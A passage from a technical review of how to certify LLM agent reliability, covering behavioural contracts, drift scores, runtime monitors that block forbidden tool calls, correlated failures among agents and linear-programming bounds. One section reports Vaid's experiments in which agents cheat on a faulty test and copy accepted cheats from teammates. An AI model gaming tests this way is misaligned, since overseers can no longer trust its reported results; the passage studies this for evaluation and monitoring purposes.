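C(t) is the weighted share of rules satisfied, and the weights $w_c$ and $w_d$ add up to 1. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. The reference distribution comes from sessions in which the agent behaved well.

Suppose the refund agent breaks one of ten equally weighted rules, so the first term is 0.1 before weighting. In the reference sessions, half its actions were lookups and half were replies, but recently only a quarter were lookups. The divergence is then 0.049. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the drift score is 0.085. The fall in lookups may appear before any excessive refund and so serve as an early warning, but it may also be harmless, for example if customers have started asking simpler questions.

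Bhardwaj models the score as a process that random noise disturbs and enforcement pulls back:

$$dD = (\alpha - \gamma D)\,dt + \sigma\,dW.$$

Here α is the drift rate, the steady push away from the reference behaviour. In the discussion of testing, α stood for the false-certification rate, which is unrelated. The recovery rate γ is the strength of the correction, and σ is the size of the noise. Push and correction balance at D = α/γ. With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.2 per turn, they balance at D = 0.1, and the gap between the average D and this level halves about every 3.5 turns.

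The theorem about this process includes the result that the long-run mean is below 1 if γ exceeds α. This adds nothing, because the score lies between 0 and 1 by definition, even for an agent without a contract. The useful results are the level α/γ and the bound on large deviations from it:

$$P\big(D > \alpha/\gamma + \eta\big) \le e^{-\gamma\eta^2/\sigma^2}.$$

With σ = 0.02, the probability that the score exceeds 0.2 at any single moment after the process has settled is at most 0.7%. Over 100 turns, the union bound only guarantees that at most 67% of sessions exceed 0.2 on at least one turn.

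The data do not fit the model well. Bhardwaj tested four models in 12-turn sessions. GPT-5.2's average score stayed near 0.083 for eight turns, then rose to 0.169 by turn 12. In the equation, an average that starts below its long-run level does the opposite, rising fastest at first and then flattening out. Bhardwaj also writes in the abstract that enforcement keeps drift at "D∗ < 0.27". The highest score in the experiment was 0.264, so that figure describes the 12 turns observed and does not establish a limit for longer sessions.

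### What the evaluation measured

Bhardwaj reports 1,980 sessions in four experiments. The main experiment tested seven models from six companies on ten financial-advice tasks. Each model completed 30 six-turn sessions with the contract and 30 without it, and GPT-4o-mini judged every turn against 12 rules.

With the contract, hard compliance ranged from 88% to 100%, depending on the model. This is the share of hard-rule checks that the agent passed, not the share of sessions without a hard violation. The violation counts imply six hard rules and 36 checks per session. An agent that failed two checks in every session would score 94.4%, even though every session contained a violation. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.6%, with an average of 1.93 hard violations per session.

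The contract significantly improved hard compliance for two models, by 4.5 percentage points for Mistral Large 3 and 3.2 for Claude Opus 4.6. The prompt may explain most of this improvement, because only agents with a contract saw the rules in their instructions, and hard violations triggered no correction. The added text also led Microsoft's content filter, on its stricter setting, to block 40–60% of legitimate sessions, partly because the rules contained words such as "prohibited". Bhardwaj used a less restrictive setting for the experiments.

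The main result is that contracted agents detected 5.2–6.8 soft violations per session that the baseline missed. But the baseline had no detector during its sessions, so it could not have detected any.

Bhardwaj later ran the baseline's recorded sessions through the same evaluator, which found only 0.00–0.30 soft violations per session. If the evaluator worked equally well on both sets of sessions, the contracted agents broke the soft rules far more often than the baseline did; otherwise, the two counts aren't comparable. Neither possibility supports Bhardwaj's interpretation that the contract revealed violations that were already occurring without it.

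GPT-5.2 averaged 6.07 soft violations per six-turn session, and the reported effect size implies that almost every session had exactly six. One rule probably failed on every turn, because of either the agent's behaviour or the judge's interpretation of the rule. Bhardwaj describes a study comparing the judge with a human expert on 7,200 decisions, but the level of agreement is missing from the discussion section, where it was supposed to be reported.

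The recovery rates of 17–100% come from the 12-turn sessions with four models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 recovered from every violation within the window, Llama 3.3 70B from 50% and Mistral Large 3 from 17%. A high recovery rate doesn't mean violations are rare, since GPT-5.2 averaged 15.7 soft violations per session. When there are no violations to recover from, Bhardwaj records the rate as 100% in one experiment and 0% in another.

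A further experiment removed parts of the contract to test what each contributes. Removing recovery left the number of soft violations unchanged for all four models. Only a composite reliability score that includes recovery fell, by about 0.2. The average drift score did not change either, although the drift model predicts that weaker correction raises it.

Bhardwaj describes this experiment as 600 independent sessions, but independent samples would be unlikely to agree to two decimal places for every model. The token count suggests that the program scored 120 sessions five times each. The reported 3.11 million tokens average about 26,000 per session if there were 120 sessions, close to the 24,500 in the main experiment, but only about 5,200 if there were 600. If the program did rescore the same sessions, the experiment can't show how recovery affects an agent's behaviour.

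### Checking actions before they happen

For rules about actions, a program can check each tool call before it runs. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) does this with assume-guarantee contracts written in a temporal logic for finite runs. The contracts' basic statements are tests that a program can decide without a language model, such as "the agent is calling the refund tool" or "the amount is at most 200". The software, ContrAgent, translates each formula into a finite automaton and updates it after every action.

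Suppose the refund agent must check the policy before it pays. If it proposes a refund first, the monitor rejects the call and returns an instruction to check the policy. A rule that requires a confirmation after each refund is harder to enforce. The monitor can remind the agent, but it can't establish a violation until the session ends without a confirmation.

Xiao and colleagues tested the software on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields, including some tasks that the rules forbid. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

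| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model as guard | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, putting the rules in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. This is strong evidence for checking calls outside the model when a program can read the relevant facts directly.

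The result depends on having the right rules. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs, the same contracts caught about 75% of them. Correcting the readings from the most influential test raised that share by only 0.3 percentage points, so the main problem was missing rules. The monitor also can't detect harm in free text, such as false advice.

These contracts have no probability bound. Each gives a verdict on one session, and the company can calculate a pass rate by counting verdicts. It may not need a pass rate for the refund limit if every refund passes through the monitor and the monitor reads the amount and the limit correctly.

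Other systems without probability bounds govern permissions and resources:

- Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, combine the agent's authorisation, its owner's rules and the website's rules. The strictest of the three decides whether to permit an action, deny it or send it for review. A refund within the agent's limit may therefore still need a manager's approval.
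- Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, limit tokens, tool calls, money and time. They cite two agents that got stuck in a loop for eleven days and ran up a 47,000-dollar bill. When an agent delegates work, the budgets it hands out may not exceed its own. A time limit also ensures that a run ends, but it doesn't show how often the agent behaves well before then.

*ProbGuard* (2025), earlier called Pro2Guard, learns a Markov chain from recorded runs, whose states are simplified descriptions of the situation. It then estimates the probability of a future violation and intervenes when it is too high.

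In the three-state refund model in which a breach is ten times as likely on the turn after a soft violation, the probability of a breach within ten turns is 0.26% from the compliant state and 0.47% from the soft-violation state. With a threshold of 0.4%, the program would intervene after a rude reply, before any excessive refund.

Bhardwaj calls ProbGuard reactive because it learns from past runs, and calls contracts proactive because developers write them in advance. In operation, however, ProbGuard acts before a predicted violation, while Bhardwaj's loop corrects a violation that has already happened, so the labels are nearly reversed.

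ProbGuard improved safety in tests with household-style embodied agents and autonomous driving. The accuracy of its predictions depends on whether its simplified states keep the details that affect risk. If two conversations map to the same state in its Markov chain but only one customer is pressing for an excessive refund, both get the same risk estimate. A new version of the agent's model can also make the learned probabilities wrong.

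### Choosing p and T from measured behaviour

A realistic requirement should reflect what agents can do, but published reliability figures measure different things. One common measure is pass^k, the share of test cases in which all k repeated trials succeed. If an agent has a 95% chance of success on every trial, it passes all five trials in 77% of cases. The average success rate isn't enough to calculate pass^k. With an average of 90%, pass^5 is 59% if all cases are equally difficult, but 90% if nine cases in ten always succeed and the tenth always fails.

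Song recommends three to five trials per case. Every trial must pass for safety rules, while a quality rule might require 95% of cases to pass all their trials. Suppose the company runs 20 safety cases five times each without a failure. If all 100 runs are independent, this supports a pass probability of at least 97% at 95% confidence. If repeated trials of a case always agree, the company effectively has only 20 observations, which support at least 86%. A "100%" gate is therefore a sensible release rule, but passing it does not show that the agent is perfectly safe. Song's case studies do not test how well the gate works, since one has no language model and the other uses invented numbers, as Song acknowledges.

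The definition of success matters as much as the number of trials. On τ²-bench, another set of customer-service tasks, Claude 3.7 got the correct outcome in all four trials for 25–60% of tasks, depending on the field. When Xiao and colleagues also required every trial to follow procedure, the figure was 0% in all three fields. Most of the difference came from one rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the figures were 59%, 26% and 19%. The company should therefore decide which procedural lapses are serious enough to be hard violations before it chooses p.

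A reliability test should use sessions as long as those it is meant to certify. In Bhardwaj's main experiment, GPT-5.2 had no hard violations in 30 contracted sessions of six turns. Even if turns are independent and the judge made no mistakes, these 180 turns establish with 95% confidence only that at least 19% of 100-turn sessions would have no hard violations. The true figure may be much higher, but the test is too short to show it.

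*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple rule for extrapolating success rates to longer tasks. Ord found that a constant failure rate per minute fits results on research-engineering tasks well, with minutes measured by how long a human would need for the task rather than by the agent's running time. One rationale, given in Forethought's web version of the paper, is that a task consists of steps, any of which can end the attempt.

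If the agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, the model gives a success probability of

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

Ord later revised this view after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. In Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the conclusion is that the failure rate probably falls as a task continues. Agents therefore do better than the constant-rate model predicts on tasks longer than h, but worse on shorter ones. The more flexible formula is $S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^\kappa}$, where κ below 1 means a falling failure rate. For an agent with h = 60 minutes, and κ = 0.6 as an illustration, the difference is large at high success rates:

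| Required success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, falling failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 95% | 4.4 minutes | 47 seconds |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

The rate can fall even if agents don't become more careful. If some tasks are harder than others, agents tend to fail the hard ones early, so the attempts that continue are mostly on easier tasks.

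The company can't use its 100 turns in these formulas, because the formulas concern task completion and human working time. It can fit the same curves to the turn of each session's first hard violation, but six violations are too few to distinguish a constant rate from a falling one. Until it has more data, it should not certify short sessions by assuming a constant rate and extrapolating from long ones, because this would overstate the short sessions' reliability if the rate falls.

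Cheating rates are closer to the company's measure because they count whole runs. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts a run as cheating if the agent goes outside the permitted scope or takes a prohibited action. A language model reviews the full run and may miss some cases, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds.

Such a rate still can't replace the company's own test. If a monitor found cheating in 4% of an agent's evaluation runs, the agent wouldn't necessarily complete 96% of customer sessions without a hard violation, because evaluations and customer sessions have different tasks, rules and opportunities to break them.

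## Combining agents whose failures are correlated

A company may split its refund agent into a chain of five, with separate agents to read the request, find the order, check the policy, set the amount and write the reply. If the company has already tested each agent against its contract, it would like to calculate the whole chain's reliability from those results.

Bhardwaj does this by multiplying. If each agent keeps its contract in 95% of sessions and each of the four handoffs succeeds in 98%, the chain succeeds with probability at least

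$$0.95^5 \times 0.98^4 \approx 0.714.$$

The product relies on conditional independence. Once an agent has received a valid handoff, its chance of keeping its contract must not depend on what happened inside the agent before it. Let $E_A$ and $E_B$ be the events that agents A and B keep their contracts, and $E_h$ the event that the handoff is valid. The assumption is then

$$P(E_B \mid E_A \cap E_h) = P(E_B \mid E_h).$$

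Two agents' failures can be correlated even if the agents share only their customers. Suppose 10% of customers write confusing messages, and each agent independently fails on half of these and never fails with other customers. Each agent then fails in 5% of sessions. Both fail in 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5% of sessions, which is ten times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent across all sessions.

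Software engineers met this problem when they tried to make software safer by having different people write separate versions of the same program. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar echoes come from a threat. In 1984 they ran every version on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But several versions failed on the same test much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight versions failed. The programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

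### When correlation helps and when it hurts

Bhardwaj warns that the product is "optimistic" when two agents in a chain share a model. A later paper by Bhardwaj and colleagues shows that the opposite is true. If two agents succeed with probabilities a and b, then

$$P(\text{both succeed}) = ab + \mathrm{Cov}, \qquad P(\text{both fail}) = (1-a)(1-b) + \mathrm{Cov}.$$

The covariance, Cov, is the same number in both equations, and it is positive if the agents tend to fail together. When it is positive, multiplying the agents' probabilities underestimates the reliability of a chain, which needs both agents to succeed, and overestimates the reliability of a redundant pair, which needs only one.

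As with the two refund checks described earlier, wrongly assuming independence causes a far more serious error for a redundant pair than for a chain. If two agents that are each 95% reliable always fail together, the chain is 95% reliable instead of the predicted 90.25%, but the redundant pair fails 5% of the time instead of the predicted 0.25%, or 20 times as often.

With three or more agents in a chain, multiplying their success rates can overestimate the chain's reliability even if every pair is positively correlated. Suppose three agents each succeed in half of sessions, and each pair succeeds together in 26%, slightly more than the 25% expected from independence. Exactly two agents might succeed in 72% of sessions, none in 26%, and all three in only 2%, while the product of their success rates is 12.5%.

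### Agents that share a model

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how strongly the failures of language-model agents overlap. They ran 18,000 missions in which one agent passed its work to another. The first agent always ran mistral-small-24b. The second ran the same model in 6,000 missions, a smaller model from the same vendor in another 6,000, and a model from a different vendor in the remaining 6,000. The missions were retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Ordinary code scored them, so a judge's mistakes could not create the overlap. The researchers registered their hypotheses and sample sizes before collecting the results.

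| Second agent's model | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both fail, if independent | Share of failed missions in which both failed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Different model, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Different vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.4% | 107 |

Here, a mission fails if at least one agent fails. The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. It would be 1 if the failures were independent.

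When the agents shared a model, 59.7% of the chains succeeded, compared with the 38.1% predicted by multiplying the agents' success rates. The second copy added little as a backup, succeeding in only 8% of the missions that the first agent failed. The model from another vendor succeeded in 13% of those missions, and the smaller model from the same vendor in 3%. A weaker model can therefore be a worse backup than a second copy, even though its failures are less closely associated with the first agent's.

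Changing the model clearly reduced the association between failures. Also changing the vendor had no consistent effect. The share of joint failures was higher with the different-vendor model, mainly because the smaller same-vendor model often failed alone, which lowers the share whether or not failures are associated. The odds ratio isn't affected by this, and it did not differ statistically significantly between the two substitutes.

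In two additional layouts, where the agents worked separately, sharing a model again produced the strongest association. The odds ratio was lower with a different vendor in all three layouts, but significantly so in only one. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a modest vendor effect, particularly since it tried only one model for each condition.

The substitutes also differed from the original in ability, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a weaker or stronger one. The missions came from only six task generators. If every model nearly always failed two of the six, about a third of missions would be joint failures even if the agents shared no particular weakness. The pooled counts don't show how much of the overlap came from generators that were hard for every model.

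Failure rates near 40% are also far above the refund agent's 2%. In a smaller run, the stronger grok-4.5 was the first agent and failed only 33 of 1,901 missions, but the second agent failed all 33 too. If their failures were independent, both would have failed on about two missions. Some of this overlap may have occurred because the first agent passed bad work to the second, but that can't explain the results from the other two layouts, where the agents never saw each other's output.

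The researchers ran the three conditions one after another on a single day, so a change in the service could have affected them differently. As a check, one layout included a pair of agents whose models never changed. None of 15 comparisons showed a significant change in that pair's association. The researchers chose the odds ratio as their main measure after seeing the results, but their registered measure also shows less association with a different vendor's model than with the same one.

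Larger comparisons do find that models from the same developer agree more on their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% for random guesses. Sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and sharing a base architecture with 7.6 points. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors even after accounting for these similarities, so using better models may reduce failures without making them more independent.

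According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction. These correlations are therefore weaker evidence of shared flaws than agreement on wrong answers would be.

A company could measure how different two models are instead of relying on vendor names. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed the answers of 38 models to see how much structure each pair shared, and checked how often the models gave the same wrong answers on ten other benchmarks. Agreement beyond chance fell from a score of 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. The measure could help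 a company choose a backup model, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance predicts.

### Voting among agents

A majority vote of three agents fails when at least two of them fail. If each agent fails in 5% of sessions and the failures are independent, the vote fails in 0.7%. If half of each agent's failures come from a cause that makes all three fail at once, the vote's failure rate rises to 2.7%.

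Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, tested a vote on a real task, reading a chemical's hazard codes from a web page. GPT-5-mini made no errors in 90 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash made seven in 87, and a small Qwen model made 30 in 90. The vote made one error in 90 runs. It protected against the weak model but was no better than using GPT-5-mini alone. The runs covered only nine chemicals, so the results can't show whether the vote and GPT-5-mini differ in reliability.

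The component that counts the votes, called the voter, can fail too, and then the number of agents no longer matters. Tunctürk and colleagues calculated that a voter with a 5% error rate would largely cancel the vote's advantage over the middle model. The risk is greater if the voter is itself a language model, because it may share the errors of the agents it judges.

### Bounds without a dependence assumption

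The rule for two contracts, a + b − 1, extends to m agents with success probabilities $a_1, \dots, a_m$:

$$P(\text{all succeed}) \ge \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{m} (1-a_i)\Big).$$

This bound is zero whenever the average success probability is at most 1 − 1/m. For example, if four agents each succeed with probability 0.75, each could fail in a different quarter of the sessions, so that every session contains a failure.

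Although Bhardwaj and colleagues call the bound correct but useless in such cases, it is nearly as good as the product when the agents are reliable, as it was with two contracts. Five agents that each succeed in 99% of sessions are guaranteed to all succeed in 95.0% of sessions with no assumption about how their failures are related, and in 95.1% if their failures are independent. For the chain in Bhardwaj's example, dropping the independence assumption lowers the guarantee only from 0.714 to 0.67. A company that needs a chain to succeed 95% of the time will usually gain more by improving its agents than by trying to prove that they fail independently.

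For redundant agents, in contrast, the assumption-free bound guarantees only that the pair is at least as reliable as its better member, because the weaker agent may fail in every session in which the better one fails. To claim higher reliability, the company needs data on how often both agents fail in the same session.

### Why more data can make a fitted model worse

An analyst can use such data to fit a model of the dependence. In the one-factor Gaussian model, a common choice, each agent has a hidden score in each session and succeeds if the score is high enough. Part of the score is shared by all agents, and the rest is specific to each agent. The analyst adjusts the shared part until the model matches the success rates of single agents and pairs.

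Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example with three agents that each succeed in 60% of missions, where each pair succeeds together in 46.5%. The fitted model predicts that all three succeed in 39.2%, but the true figure could be as low as 33.0%. The first and second agents both succeed in 46.5% of missions, and the first and third both succeed in 46.5%. These two groups of missions lie within the 60% where the first agent succeeds, so they must overlap in at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33.0% of all missions. Some joint distribution attains this minimum, and data on single agents and pairs can't distinguish it from the fitted model.

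A lower confidence bound based on the fitted model subtracts a margin for sampling error from 39.2%. The margin shrinks as the data grow, but the gap of 6.2 percentage points between the model and the truth doesn't. With enough data, the bound therefore almost always lies above the true value.

In a simulation with 200 samples of each size, a nominal 95% bound was correct for 36% of samples with 250 missions, 7% with 500 and 1% with 2,000. When the researchers generated the data from the Gaussian model, the bound was correct about 95% of the time at every size. The problem arises only when the model is wrong and overestimates reliability. In this example, the company could also avoid it by running all three agents on the same missions and counting how often they all succeed.

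### A floor from measured joint successes

Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid choosing a model by considering every joint distribution that fits the measurements. With m agents there are $2^m$ patterns of success and failure, and the probability $x_c$ of each pattern c is unknown. For every group S of agents whose joint success rate $\nu_S$ is known, the probabilities of the patterns in which all of S succeed must add up to that rate. A linear program, a standard method for optimising a sum under such constraints, then finds the smallest possible probability that all agents succeed:

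$$\min_x\; x_{1\dots 1} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c:\, c_i = 1 \text{ for all } i \in S} x_c = \nu_S, \qquad \sum_c x_c = 1, \qquad x_c \ge 0.$$

The true distribution is among the candidates, so the minimum can't exceed the true reliability.

For three similar agents, the program is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose each succeeds in 95% of sessions and each pair succeeds together in 93%. Let r be the unknown probability that all three succeed. The measurements then determine every other pattern:

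| Pattern | Probability |
|---|---|
| All three succeed | r |
| A particular pair succeeds and the third agent fails | 0.93 − r |
| A particular agent succeeds alone | r − 0.91 |
| None succeeds | 0.94 − r |

Suppose three agents each succeed in 95% of sessions, and each pair succeeds together in 93%. Let r be the probability that all three succeed. The probability that only a given pair succeeds is then 0.93 − r. Each agent belongs to two pairs, so it succeeds alone with probability 0.95 − r − 2(0.93 − r) = r − 0.91. Probabilities cannot be negative, so r lies between 0.91 and 0.93. The individual success rates alone would guarantee only that r is at least 0.85, and multiplying them, which assumes independent failures, would give 0.857.

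The table also bounds how often redundancy fails, since all three agents fail together in at most 0.94 − 0.91, or 3%, of sessions. Without the data on pairs, the company could only bound this at 5%. If the agents failed independently, the figure would be about 0.01%.

Measured rates contain sampling error, so Bhardwaj and colleagues replace each one with an exact Clopper–Pearson interval and divide the permitted error among the intervals. If the rates above came from 300 sessions, the floor would fall from 0.91 to about 0.82. This lower floor is still valid for any pattern of dependence between the agents, but the sessions must be independent.

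The researchers applied the method to four agents running the same model on 717 missions. Using the success rates of single agents and pairs, the certified floor was 24.55%. Adding the joint success rate of each group of three raised it to 41.16%. All four agents actually succeeded in 53.3% of missions.

Most of the remaining gap comes from sampling error. Without it, the rates for single agents, pairs and triples would put the answer between 0.527 and 0.534. A direct count is better when available, because the 53.3% alone gives an exact lower bound of about 0.50. The linear program is useful mainly when the company has tested smaller groups of agents together but never the complete system.

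The method was already known in reliability engineering. *Bounds on System Reliability by Linear Programming* (Song and Der Kiureghian, 2003) showed that it can compute bounds for any arrangement of components. Its main limitation is the number of patterns, which exceeds a million with only 20 agents. Bhardwaj and colleagues leave larger systems to future work and suggest column generation, which adds patterns to the linear program only as needed. *Linear Programming by Delayed Column Generation for Bounds on Reliability* describes the use of this technique in structural engineering.

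### Violations that spread

All these calculations treat each agent's success rate as fixed. When agents can read one another's work, a violation by one can change the success rates of the others. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code always failed that test, and the instructions forbade code written just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the fault.

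When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave teams a shared record of earlier submissions, in which an automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other agents from cheating. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they arrived before the system accepted the cheat. With a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record showed no verdict, compared with 82% when it marked the cheat as accepted.

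Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted cheater, and every agent saw the work of six neighbours. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others cheated 2% of the time. This comparison is weaker evidence of copying than the experiments with edited records, because neighbours work on the same problem and agents may cheat more on some problems than on others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

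The spread also depends on the model. Most of the agents ran GPT-5.6-luna, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The task also gave agents an unusually strong incentive to cheat, since no honest solution could pass.

Even so, the experiments show that the assumption-free bound is valid only if the agents' individual success rates still apply when they work together. Suppose 16 agents each comply 93% of the time when alone, and then all read one another's submissions. The chance that no agent cheats in the first round is 31%. If 94% of agents cheat after seeing a cheating submission and 4% cheat otherwise, each agent complies 34% of the time in the next round. A bound calculated from the original 93% would be wrong, even though it requires no assumption about correlation.

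The company therefore has to measure each agent's success rate inside the team, with the shared record in place. If its refund agents consult earlier sessions, one excessive refund that the system approved could serve as a precedent in later sessions. A run of 300 clean sessions might then show only that the first violation hasn't happened yet. To get independent samples, the company would have to clear the record and restart the whole team many times, counting each restart as one observation.

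## One requirement in four notations, and how independent their agreement is

The refund requirement fits all four traditions. As a PCTL formula, it is

$$P_{\ge 0.95}(G^{\le 100}\,\neg \mathit{breach}).$$

As a hypothesis test, it concerns the agent's unknown rate of clean sessions, θ:

$$H_0: \theta < 0.95 \quad\text{against}\quad H_1: \theta \ge 0.95.$$

With 300 sessions, the company certifies the agent if at most eight contain a breach. In a robust MDP, the analyst checks the agent's policy π against every model in the uncertainty set:

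$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \Pr\nolimits_{P}^{\pi}(G^{\le 100}\,\neg \mathit{breach}) \ge 0.95.$$

In a behavioural contract, the refund limit is a hard rule, with the clause

$$P\big[\,C_{\text{hard}}(t) = 1 \text{ for all } t \le 100 \;\big|\; \text{preconditions hold}\,\big] \ge 0.95.$$

The number 0.95 appears in all four, but it bounds a different quantity in each.

| | PCTL formula | Hypothesis test | Robust MDP | Contract clause |
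|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is random | The run | The run and the choice of sample | The run; the transition probabilities are set at their worst | The run |
| What p bounds | A probability computed from the model | The true pass rate, which nobody observes | The lowest probability in the set | The pass rate among sessions that meet the preconditions |
| Where tolerance enters | The label *breach* | The rule for failing a session | The label *breach* | δ, for soft rules only |
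| What fixes the horizon | The superscript on G | The length of the recorded sessions | The superscript on G | The session length T |
| Main assumption | The transition probabilities are right | Sessions are independent and typical of real use | The true probabilities lie in the set | The monitor judges every turn correctly |

These differences can change the verdict. Suppose the payment service supplied no limit in 20 of the 300 sessions, and the agent overpaid in ten of those and in no others. The test counts ten failures, so the agent is not certified. The contract has a precondition that the service supplies a limit, so it excludes those 20 sessions and counts no failures in the other 280.

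### 95% of sessions and 95% confidence

In the refund agent's certificate, the 95% bound concerns the agent and the 95% confidence level concerns the test. An implication links them:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{runs}}(G^{\le 100}\,\neg \mathit{breach}) < 0.95 \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr\nolimits_{\text{samples}}(\text{certify}) \le 0.05.$$

Neither number means much without the other, because the same log supports many pairs. For the company's 294 clean sessions out of 300, an exact test gives:

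| Claimed share of clean sessions | Highest confidence level at which the log supports it |
|---|---|
| At least 95% | 99.3% |
| At least 96% | 95.7% |
| At least 97% | 79.7% |
| At least 98% | 39.4% |

A vendor who advertises "98% reliable" based on this log is quoting the observed rate, which the log supports with less than 50% confidence. More data changes the confidence values in the second column even if the agent stays the same. If 2,940 of 3,000 sessions were clean, confidence in the 97% claim would rise above 99.9%.

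A PCTL formula or a robust MDP constraint has a confidence level only when the analyst estimates the probabilities from a log, as the company must.

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay, a paper about testing, mixes up its two error rates. It defines α as the limit on wrongly failing a good agent and β as the limit on wrongly passing a bad one, but its soundness theorem uses α for wrongful passes. One of its examples sets α to 5% and β to 10%, so a reader can't tell whether the risk of wrongly passing a bad agent is limited to 5% or 10%.

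Bhardwaj and colleagues use a separate symbol for the test's error rate and define a certificate as a lower bound together with its assumptions and scope. The certificate applies only to the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents named in its scope. For the refund agent, a full statement would be that, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of 100-turn sessions contain no refund above the limit, for this version of the agent and customers like those in the log, assuming that sessions are independent and the judge is accurate.

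### Three readings of (p, δ, k)

Shared symbols can also hide a disagreement. Three readings of (p, δ, k) were in circulation within six months:

- In the original definition of February 2026, k is a recovery window, and δ is the share of soft rules that an agent may break without the turn counting as deviant.
- In AgentAssay, published in March, Bhardwaj attributes a different definition to the same framework. Over k consecutive observations, the share of passes must exceed p and the drift score must stay below δ.
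- In August, Bhardwaj and colleagues restated the original and warned against a stricter version found in "some descriptions of this framework", in which the soft score may never fall more than δ below 1. The original paper's own list of contributions invites this reading, since it says that "deviations remain within tolerance δ".

The readings give different results on simple records. One example is a contract with one hard rule, the refund limit, and nine soft rules, all equally weighted, with p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 3. AgentAssay evaluates the final output of a run, so each session counts as one observation, and we assume that every session ends with an acceptable reply. With the August paper's default weight, the drift score is 0.6 times the share of rules broken if the agent's mix of actions is normal.

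| What happens in the session | Recovery window | Never beyond δ | Final reply and drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rude reply, on turn 40 | passes | fails | passes |
| Rude replies on turns 40 to 45 | fails | fails | passes |
| Three soft rules broken on turn 40 only | passes | fails | fails |
| Refund above the limit on turn 40 | fails | fails | passes |

The last row is the most worrying. Breaking one rule in ten raises the drift score only to 0.06, so an excessive refund mid-session goes unnoticed.

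Raising k also has opposite effects in the original definition and in AgentAssay. With k = 100, the original definition lets the agent be rude for 99 turns if it is civil on the 100th, while AgentAssay requires at least 96 of 100 consecutive sessions to pass. A team that raises k to collect more evidence could accidentally remove its recovery deadline.

AgentAssay includes a proposition that a passing test certifies (p, δ, k)-satisfaction, but the proof sketch covers only the pass rate and doesn't bound the drift score. An agent that behaved as in the third row in every session would pass every test of its final replies while exceeding the drift limit each time. The proposition doesn't establish that an agent meets the original definition either, since a final reply doesn't show how quickly the agent recovered. Anyone who uses the triple should state both conditions in full.

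### Who borrowed from whom

Much of the agreement between the four notations comes from their shared background in temporal logic. After PCTL appeared in 1994, researchers developed statistical model checking to decide temporal-logic formulas by sampling, and tools for interval MDPs accept the same kind of formula. Bhardwaj cites PCTL, and the contract conditions contain its probability bound and bounded "eventually", so we would expect the clause and the formula to match. The rest of the contract comes mainly from Design by Contract, Bertrand Meyer's method of attaching obligations to software components, and from assume-guarantee contracts for physical systems.

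Other parts have separate origins. Wald published the sequential test in 1945, almost half a century before PCTL, and AgentAssay takes its error rates from Wald and from Neyman and Pearson's theory of hypothesis testing. Robust MDPs come from operations research, where planners wanted policies that would still perform well if the estimated probabilities were wrong. These fields contributed ways of handling uncertainty about the system, but they are not independent sources of the 100-turn formula.

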